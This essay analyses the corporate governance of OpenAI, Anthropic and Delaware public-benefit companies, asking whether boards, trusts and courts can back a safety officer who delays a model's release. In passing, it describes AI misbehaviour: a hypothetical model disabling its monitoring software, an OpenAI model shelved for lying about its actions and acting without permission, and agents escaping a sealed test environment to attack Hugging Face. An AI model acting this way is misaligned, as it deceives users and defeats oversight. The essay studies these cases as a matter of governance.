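Most releases do not begin with the committee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company assesses whether its models risk causing severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, at which a model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it needs them even during development.

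OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and the board's committee oversees the decisions. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final judgment on whether a model is safe enough to release.

The safety staff therefore give advice, and management decides. The committee can overrule management, but it first has to learn of the disagreement. The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. Under its appendix on decision-making, the committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them or require a different course where necessary. The later memorandum is more explicit that the committee itself can halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's thresholds.

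A model that switches off its monitoring software, as in the example of the 90-day hold, would fall under "Undermining Safeguards" in OpenAI's framework. This is one of several research categories that OpenAI watches but treats less fully than the three tracked ones. If the model also has High or Critical abilities in a tracked category, the company must show that its safeguards would work despite the behavior. The chief executive in the example believes they would, and could approve the release without breaking the framework. The officer would then need the committee or the full board to step in.

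Management also decides how to interpret the framework in an emergency. In August 2026 OpenAI found that its upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity abilities. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards for that level. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company paused some of its work on models, days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures made a slowdown unnecessary. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) added that the pause covered OpenAI's largest planned training run of its kind and that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

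OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, ten days after announcing the pause. Not For Private Gain complained that by September OpenAI had still not updated the framework with safeguards for Critical models and was improvising them. OpenAI did stop, even though stopping hurt it, and it described the protections it was adding. But the same executives wrote the rule, decided what would satisfy it and chose when to resume.

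### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

A month later, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

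Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive about which actions it had and had not taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) called this a "seemingly unilateral decision" by OpenAI and did not mention the foundation's committee. Jain spoke for the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had designated had the final say. Most likely, safety researchers raised the problem and management agreed. The committee may still have contributed to the decision, since Kolter testified that its questions had delayed other models.

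The decision was expensive. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI could hope to recover some of the lost sales, since it planned to build later versions on the same underlying model. Even so, its safety staff evidently had real influence with management.

That is encouraging for OpenAI's safety staff but weak evidence about whether the foundation would back them, because management accepted the hold and Jain did not need the foundation's support. If Altman had decided to launch despite the same results, she would have needed the committee to hear of the dispute, side with her and prevail. Jackson concluded that no private company should be making such decisions, even if this one looked sensible.

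### What reaches the committee

Kolter's right to information depends on what the company's own board and managers know, and in July 2026 they knew too little. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

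In May, a team at OpenAI had already noticed agents talking to one another on an improvised message board. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about these warnings at the time. It later gave the committee oversight of the investigation, which is a sensible role but one that begins after the damage is done.

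Kolter is entitled to what the company shares with its board, so a warning that stops with a response team never reaches him. The foundation could create posts like those of Rickover's field representatives, who reported directly to Rickover. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the company to provide the foundation, free of charge, with the staff, models and research it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

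This term is generous, because the foundation could ask for company researchers to work under the committee's direction, or for access to a new model so that outside testers could examine it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation had not appointed a chief executive either. In the Musk trial, Taylor described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

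The foundation could afford its own investigators. Its stake is worth close to $200 billion, and in March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Even at $1 million each, a deliberately high estimate, 100 investigators would take a tenth of that $1 billion.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such assessors could give the committee a second source of evidence if they reported to it directly. If their findings went to management first, the committee would still rely on management to pass on bad news.

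### A lawsuit and a share listing

Musk's lawsuit challenged OpenAI's shift from charity to business and could have changed who controls the company. Four months after Kolter testified, the foundation still held its Class N shares and the power to appoint and remove directors. For a safety officer, the most useful result of the case so far is the sworn testimony about how the committee works, because OpenAI had published almost nothing about it.

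A sale of shares to the public may matter more. Not For Private Gain cited reports that OpenAI planned one for 2027 or sooner, and asked the company to confirm that the foundation's powers and the committee's contract would survive it. Both could survive, because investors often buy shares in companies whose founders keep control through a special class of stock, and OpenAI would need the foundation's approval to change the rights of Class N.

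But after a listing, investors' reactions to the foundation's decisions would show up daily in OpenAI's share price. If a hold lowered that price by 1 percent, the foundation's stake would lose about $2 billion, or twice its minimum planned spending for a year. Its directors would have to accept that loss in full view of investors and grant recipients.

### DeepMind and the parent that refused

The founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory, sold it to Google in 2014 and then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give them some independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the founders thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI, and so had considered a structure that nonprofit groups use. Google ended the talks that spring without granting them a separate structure. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main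 AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

Google had an ordinary owner's reasons to refuse DeepMind independence. It had paid for the laboratory and covered years of heavy losses, and it would have had to finance research that it could no longer direct. DeepMind had little to bargain with, since it depended on Google for money and computing power.

OpenAI's nonprofit created the business beneath it, so those who later wanted to restructure had to persuade a charity that already held control, as well as two attorneys general. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, were asking an owner to give up control. A safety officer at a company with a conventional parent should not expect that parent to become an independent backer later, when the technology is more valuable.

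Google could still support a safety officer at DeepMind against the laboratory's management. But Google's products depend on DeepMind's models, so it would share much of management's reluctance to delay them.

### The foundation on the six tests

| Test | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Weak | The foundation can replace the company's directors, but no published term lets it block the dismissal of a safety officer |
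| Resources | Partial | It can demand staff and models for its own work, but no published term protects the officer's budget |
| Information | Partial | Kolter sees what the company's board sees, and the foundation has no known investigators of its own |
| Enforcement | Fairly strong | The committee can halt a release and has delayed models, though never against known resistance |
| Durability | Moderate | The foundation's board can give up control, but must first notify California |
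| Willingness | Uncertain | The directors owe their duty to the mission, but most of them also sit on the company's board |

The low rating for removal would be the easiest to improve. The foundation and the company could amend their contract to require the committee's consent before anyone could dismiss the head of safety systems or cut that person's staff during a hold. This would copy the two-secretary rule at Naval Reactors. The change would work best if the committee's members did not also sit on the company's board.

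Suppose the company in the 90-day example had a parent like the OpenAI Foundation, with a 26 percent stake. If lost revenue is counted as lost profit, the parent would bear about $1 billion of the hold's $3.8 billion cost. Its share of the company's own expected loss from an accident would be only $260 million. A foundation that considered only its financial return would therefore release the model. If it followed its mission, it would count the full $10 billion of expected damage to society and support the hold.

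The officer's first problem would be reaching the committee. The chief executive could reject the officer's advice under the ordinary decision rule and schedule the launch for the following week. The memorandum gives Kolter a right to information from the company's board, but it gives the safety staff no right to go to him. Management could still dismiss an officer who called him anyway.

If the call got through in time, the committee would probably impose the hold, at least for the first few weeks. It has delayed models before, and unexplained tampering with monitoring software is evidence that a board can understand and defend in public. Management would then have to comply, persuade the committee to change its mind or openly break its contract with the foundation. If management broke the contract, the foundation could replace the company's directors, and California could ask a San Francisco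 court to enforce the memorandum. Either step might take longer than a launch, so the foundation would need an emergency court order to stop the model in time.

Management would have a better chance if it waited. At $42 million a day, the pressure on the nine directors who sit on both boards would grow each week. Those directors could urge the committee to accept a weaker fix or a limited release. If management had dismissed the officer in the meantime, the committee would have to rely on a replacement chosen by management to tell it on day 90 whether the fix had worked.

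## Can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust back the officer?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who elect a majority of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and do not manage it. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the Trust was designed to have no financial stake in the company and no members who also sit on its board.

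The trustees would lose no money if a hold cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But they are several steps away from the safety officer, and the share structure Anthropic adopted for its stock market listing in November 2026 gives its founders a way to overrule the trustees.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, when it closed a round of fundraising. It amended its charter, the founding document that fixes a company's purpose and voting rights, to add Class T stock, which only the Trust can hold. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this stock lets the trustees elect and remove some directors, and the number would grow as time passed and the company raised money. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found in the charter that one milestone for this growth was $6 billion in total funds raised. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024.

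The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, compared with the naval director's eight years. They elect their own successors and, according to Anthropic, consult the company when they do. A trustee who supports an unpopular hold has to satisfy only the other trustees at the end of the year, while an ordinary director has to satisfy whoever controls the shareholder vote.

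The trustees have no duty to put safety first. Anthropic's outside counsel wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees, like the directors, must use their powers to see that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's stricter rule requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. An Anthropic trustee who favored releasing a model of doubtful safety could honestly cite lost revenue as one reason.

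Class T stock also entitles the Trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Notice gives the trustees time to object or replace directors, but not the power to forbid the action.

Anthropic regarded the Trust as an experiment and let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats.

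### Was the Trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) pointed out that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders did not know how large a majority of shareholders could overrule the trustees. If a few big investors held enough votes, the Trust would have power only for as long as they tolerated it. The essay also said Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

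The charter, which a researcher obtained from the State of Delaware, did not settle the matter. The essay *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause that could be satisfied by meeting either of two thresholds. One combined approvals from several groups of shareholders, including 75 percent of the voting power of most preferred stock, the kind that investors usually buy. The other was 85 percent of all general voting power, excluding the Trust's. According to the essay, Anthropic's public description of the escape route was odd and misleading if it referred to this clause.

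In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the version of the charter in force that October. Converting Class T shares into ordinary ones required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. The charter gave shareholders no power to override the Trust, so loops inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement.

Later that month Anthropic filed the agreement and a proposed new charter with US securities regulators, as part of its application to sell shares. The filing resolves the complaint about secrecy. The new charter also changed who could defeat the trustees, by giving the founders a majority of the votes that had belonged to shareholders in general.

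### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company to prospective shareholders, sets out five classes of stock, of which only Class A was for sale to the public. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) also traces part of the arrangement to the New York Times, where a family trust has long elected most of the board.

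| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the votes, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
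| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Class F is a single share whose votes grow with the number of other votes. If *A* is the total number of Class A votes, the founders' share has

*F* = *A* × 0.501 / 0.499,

or about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 that Class A shareholders have. If Anthropic issues another million Class A shares, the founders' share gains slightly more than a million votes, so no amount of new stock can dilute their majority. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities.

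The founders can use this power only if a majority of those who remain agrees on how to vote the share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Otherwise, its votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote, but if the founders split without a majority, investors would decide it.

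Two of the seven run the company, Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. Class F therefore gives management and a few close colleagues control over most of the votes the Trust does not hold.

This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster profits. If Dario Amodei agreed with a safety officer to delay a model's release by 90 days, no hedge fund could vote him out for it, but the same share also protects him if he disagrees with the officer.

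### How founders and employees can overrule the trustees

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' votes come from their Class E shares. A month before the filing, Business Standard reported that the company planned to use these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues (*Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, 2026).

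In 2023 the threat to the Trust came from a very large majority of shareholders, which Anthropic could hardly have assembled without its investors. The founders now have 50.1 percent of the general vote, so investors who want to end the Trust need the founders' support. That makes the Trust safer from investors but not from management, the group a safety officer needs protection from.

The employees' vote will give the Trust much protection only if they prove more independent of management than OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Some joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they might refuse to help the founders weaken the body that oversees them. But management hires, promotes and can dismiss employees, and those who own shares would lose money in a long hold.

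Delaware law gives the trustees some protection, since a charter amendment normally has to start with a board resolution. Directors elected by the Trust could refuse to propose an amendment that weakened the Trust. A change to the trust agreement might not require a board resolution, so the founders' power threatens the Trust most if it extends to that agreement.

The founders' control will not last indefinitely. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes a plan for the period long after the company's leaders depart. The Trust might be a much stronger backer for a future safety officer, working under a hired chief executive with no special shares, than it is for today's officer. But Anthropic may make its riskiest decisions about AI while the founders are still there.

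### Who can go to court

A court could enforce the trust agreement, but only if certain parties asked it to. Sharma lists them as the voting trustees, Anthropic itself, the holder of the founders' Class F share and large outside shareholders.

To sue, an outside investor or group must have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power continuously for at least a year, and must keep holding it until the lawsuit ends. The calculation leaves out the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November offering and a private sale alongside it. Few investors could ever own a tenth of the voting stock in a company that can raise that much at once. A group that bought all its shares in the offering could not qualify before November 2027.

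Strategic partners have a lot of money at stake, but their Class N shares carry no votes and so don't count toward the 10 percent. Sharma adds that these limits apply only to enforcing the trust agreement, so a small shareholder may still have other legal remedies.

The founders are unlikely to sue themselves, and Anthropic would sue only if its leaders or board wanted it to. If the founders broke the agreement, enforcing it would fall mostly to the trustees. Sharma's list does not include the safety officer, or any employee who sees management withholding information from the Trust.

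### The directors and trustees

In early October 2026, loops counted seven seats on Anthropic's board. The common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had the other four seats but had filled only three, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

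The Trust had the right to a majority on the board, but did not have one while a seat was vacant. With six directors, a vote that split the Trust's directors from the others would end in a tie, which the chief executive could break.

Sharma reports that under the new charter, filling one of the Trust's seats requires additional approval. On a board of seven, the Trust needs all four of its seats for a majority. If the trustees and whoever must give that approval could not agree on a candidate, the seat could stay empty for a long time, leaving the Trust one vote short again. The trustees can guard against this by filling the seat while relations with the company are good.

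Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all run or helped run very large organizations, so they know how a chief executive presents bad news and what a delayed product costs. None made a career in AI safety, so a safety officer explaining why a model had switched off its monitoring software would be talking to intelligent people from outside the field.

The trustees come from an equally wide range of fields. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, works in global health. Newer members include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Anthropic emphasized Cuéllar's background in law and international affairs. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026. When he was appointed, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees are independent of management and investors and hold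 no equity. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The criticism is fair with regard to expertise, but a backer does not always need to know more than the officer. The senators who saved Rickover's career in 1953 were not nuclear engineers, and they succeeded because the Navy needed their votes. Bernanke has experience making unpopular decisions under pressure from markets, which may be more useful 60 days into a hold than understanding neural networks well. The lack of expertise becomes a serious problem when management and the officer disagree about what a test result means, because the trustees then have to rely on someone else's judgment.

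### From the Trust to the safety officer

As Popular AI points out, the S-1 states that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as more powerful, able to stop company decisions. The trustees choose directors and give advice. The directors supervise the chief executive, who runs the company where the safety officer works.

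Anthropic's closest equivalent to the safety officer is its Responsible Scaling Officer. The title comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling models that could cause catastrophic harm. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this work.

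Anthropic's officer and chief executive together make the final judgment on a model's risks and on the resulting plan to develop or release it. If both must agree, the officer can stop a release by refusing. OpenAI's safety staff, by comparison, can only give advice.

It is less clear what happens after the officer refuses. Sharma asks how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the Trust, and the same question applies to the chief executive and the officer, who share the decision. A chief executive who can replace the officer does not need the officer's agreement, so a refusal would mean little unless someone else controlled who holds the post.

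Being co-founders gave Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, protection that the policy did not. Both also belong to the group of seven that controls the Class F share, so any chief executive would have found it awkward to dismiss them. But a founder's wealth and reputation depend heavily on the company's success. An officer promoted from the staff would have less to gain from a release and much less protection against dismissal.

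The policy gives the Trust a direct say in one situation. If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its model adds relatively little risk, given the risks that other companies' systems already pose, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, which sets out the company's assessment. The trustees can withhold approval themselves, without replacing any directors.

It makes sense to be especially strict about this argument, because any company can say that its rivals are about to do the same dangerous thing, and if they all say it, nobody stops. But management chooses which argument to rely on, so a chief executive who expected the trustees to resist could cite the company's own safeguards instead and would no longer need the trustees' approval. The rule would be harder to avoid if it also applied whenever the Responsible Scaling Officer objected.

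### What the trustees can find out

The trustees can learn bad news about a model from management, from the directors they elected, or from published reports. They have no known investigators or laboratory of their own, and no equivalent of Rickover's field representatives.

The directors are the most promising of these sources because they can question executives. But a director owes loyalty to Anthropic as a whole and may be unwilling to pass on everything said in a board meeting. The trustees can help most through their choice of directors. They can appoint a director who will ask to speak to the Responsible Scaling Officer without the chief executive in the room, and remove one who never does.

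The trustees can also speak publicly through Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of how well the company is pursuing its mission, which ends with a commentary from the Trust. They could use the commentary to tell investors and officials that something was wrong, but an annual publication is too slow to help an officer whose hold expires in 90 days.

Outside evaluators could tell the trustees more. METR, which OpenAI has also let inside to assess its models, examined internal data at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought the details could help other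 developers move faster.

In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much progress was speeding up. A trustee who read only that report would have had too reassuring a picture of one of the most important risks the company faces.

Anthropic had a plausible reason to keep the evidence from its competitors, but that reason does not apply to the trustees, who could promise to keep it confidential. An agreement to send METR's full findings to the Trust and management on the same day would greatly improve the trustees' position without requiring them to hire anyone.

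### Protected money at Meta

Trustees who wanted their own experts would need money that management could not cut off. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, arranged funding of this kind for its Oversight Board, a group of outsiders who review decisions about users' posts. In 2019 it committed $130 million to a trust that pays for the board, and it added $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so an executive who disliked a ruling could not take the money back.

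The Oversight Board has its own staff and can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post. But its recommendations about Meta's general policies are only advice, and it has no power over who runs Meta or when a product launches. Anthropic's Trust, by contrast, has influence over who runs the company but no known staff to investigate what the company is doing.

Combining the two would not be expensive. At $1 million a year each, the same deliberately high figure used for the OpenAI Foundation, 26 investigators would cost $130 million over five years. That sum is about a tenth of one percent of what Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales.

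### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, within weeks of the share listing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

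A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, it would wait for industry-wide measures. The company then accepted a delay on its own.

The trustees may have encouraged the delay, since advising the company's leaders is one of their jobs. But the chief executive announced and defended it, so the Trust didn't have to use its power to impose it on him. Like OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the delay is evidence about what management will accept. The Trust's willingness to insist on something management opposes remains untested.

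The episode does illustrate a benefit of founder control. Amodei could postpone a flagship product soon after Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion, and the new investors could not outvote the founders. A safety officer who agrees with Anthropic's founders is in an unusually strong position.

### The 90-day hold at Anthropic

Anthropic is larger than the company in the 90-day example, which has $40 billion in annual revenue. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. If the other figures in the example grew in proportion, a 90-day hold would cost Anthropic about $6.4 billion, or $71 million a day.

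Anthropic could afford a hold. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the share offering at $131 billion. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic needs its revenue to keep rising to meet those commitments, which gives management a reason to resist even a hold that the company can easily survive.

Suppose the Responsible Scaling Officer refuses to approve the model's release, but the chief executive argues that the company's other safeguards are enough. That argument does not depend on what rival models can do, so the policy does not require the Trust's approval. If the chief executive then appoints an officer more willing to approve the release, the company could release the model before the trustees have heard the first officer's side.

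The outcome changes if the first officer reaches the trustees in time. They would have to decide whether the officer was right, probably with help from an outside evaluator, and then persuade the directors they had elected. If all four of the Trust's seats were filled and those directors agreed, the board could vote four to three to order management to keep the hold. If one of the four disagreed, the vote would go the other way. The trustees could remove that director and elect another, but the replacement would need time to understand the case.

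If the board ordered the hold, the chief executive would have to obey, resign or fight. Fighting would mean asking the other founders and the employees to overrule the Trust, in effect to vote for releasing a model that tampers with its own monitoring. Many employees would probably refuse at first. They would be more likely to agree if a rival released a better model, or if management could point to a partial fix and say that the danger had passed.

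The trustees know this too, and it may make them cautious. Say that insisting on the hold would prevent an expected *H* dollars of damage to society, that there is a probability *p* that the founders and employees would respond by stripping the Trust of its power, and that the trustees value their ability to prevent later accidents at *V*. They should insist only if

(1 − *p*) × *H* > *p* × *V*.

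In the original example, *H* is $10 billion. If *p* is 20 percent, the trustees should insist only if they value their future influence at less than $40 billion. Trustees who expect later models to be far more dangerous might give way this time and save their power for a worse case. The calculation leaves out what management learns from watching the trustees give way, which is a good reason to resist earlier than the formula implies.

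| Test | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Weak | The Trust can replace most directors, but no known rule requires its consent before management dismisses the officer |
| Resources | Weak | It has no known power over the officer's budget and no known staff of its own |
| Information | Partial | It receives notice of major changes and must approve some Risk Reports, but management writes them |
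| Enforcement | Moderate | It can withhold approval in one stated case and otherwise has to work through its directors |
| Durability | Moderate | Investors alone cannot overrule it, but the founders and employees together can |
| Willingness | Fairly strong | The trustees have no shares to lose, though they have not yet had to defy management in public |

The Trust has better reasons than the OpenAI Foundation to support an officer, but fewer means of doing so. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly, while Anthropic's trustees usually need four directors to do it for them. Anthropic could close much of that gap by amending the Responsible Scaling Policy to require the Trust's approval for any release that the Responsible Scaling Officer opposed and for any decision to replace the officer during a hold. The second requirement matters more, because without it management could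 get past an objection by replacing the officer.

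## Does a public-benefit charter give the officer anything to enforce?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors have a legal duty to consider more than profit. Delaware law gives a safety officer no right to enforce that duty in court if the chief executive overrides the officer's hold order. The law protects directors who support a hold, but it gives outsiders very little power to make them do so.

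### The duty to balance

Delaware introduced the public-benefit corporation in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires these for-profit companies to name at least one specific public benefit in their charters. Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

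The section does not specify how much weight each interest deserves, and the named benefit can be too broad to settle a dispute. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2021 charter, in which the company promised to develop AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions refer to "the long term benefit of humanity". A chief executive who wants to release a model and an officer who wants to hold it can both claim to serve that purpose.

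Courts also defer to directors on how they strike the balance. A decision satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that studied the officer's test results and released the model anyway would probably meet this standard, but one that refused to look at them would have trouble showing that its decision was informed. The officer's evidence therefore has some legal value even though the officer cannot sue.

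Directors who fail that test are still unlikely to owe damages. Many Delaware charters free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though they cannot do so for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a director who has no conflict of interest and fails to balance the required interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict.

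Section 366 requires the company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company need not publish the report or hire an outside assessor unless its charter or bylaws require it. Anthropic goes further by publishing its report every year. However, section 366 does not specifically require a company to disclose that management overrode its safety officer.

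### Who can sue

Under section 365, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance, and section 367 requires them to hold, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

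That exception makes a large difference at AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake is worth close to $200 billion, so 2 percent of OpenAI, which is not listed, is worth about $15 billion. At Anthropic, which is listed, the threshold is $2 million. A senior safety officer there might own enough stock to sue as a shareholder, and several employees could combine their holdings to reach the threshold. The $2 million threshold is also far easier to meet than the 10 percent that an outside shareholder needs to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement.

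The officer would still have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational, and would need an emergency court order before the company released the model. Section 367 does not bar the company from firing an employee who sues. Other shareholders with $2 million of stock may prefer an early release.

### How xAI gave up its status

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Section 363 in Justia's *2019 Delaware Code* (2019) made this harder by requiring the holders of two-thirds of the voting stock to approve a change of status. By the time of Justia's *2020 Delaware Code* (2020), lawmakers had replaced that rule with an unrelated provision about nonprofits.

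The ordinary procedure for amending a charter now applies. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve it, unless the charter requires more. Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation could each obstruct such a change, so both companies have protection that the statute alone does not provide.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no such obstacle that is publicly known. Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status* reports that xAI had the status in Nevada when it launched in March 2023 and had removed it by May 9, 2024, about 14 months later. Nevada has its own law for these companies. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, that law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report.

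Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI when xAI dropped its public-benefit status. The change became widely known only in 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A safety officer who had joined xAI because of its legal purpose could have lost that protection without any public debate.

### Directors' duty to watch for danger

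Directors of every Delaware company, with or without a public-benefit charter, also have a duty of oversight. It dates from a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark, and lawyers call suits over it Caremark claims. Directors can breach the duty by making no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or by deliberately ignoring clear warnings ("red flags"). A 2006 case, Stone v. Ritter, classified such breaches as disloyalty, so a charter that excuses carelessness does not excuse them.

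For years these suits almost always failed. According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), the judge who decided the Caremark case described their legal basis as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, so any money they recover goes to the company. To pursue the claim without the board's consent, they typically have to show, before they can question witnesses, that a majority of directors face a substantial likelihood of liability.

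In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court made the duty more demanding in a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker. Three people had died in a listeria outbreak after eating the company's products. According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019), the directors pointed to the company's sanitation manuals and outside testing, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for hearing about safety, and its minutes did not mention repeated positive tests for listeria. The court let the suit proceed. Jones Day (2019) quotes its reasoning that a board must try to stay informed about an issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". Blue Bell was privately held, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes, so an AI company cannot avoid the duty by staying private.

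### What Boeing's directors did not hear

The 2021 Boeing case is closer to an AI safety dispute because people inside the company had raised concerns. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety.

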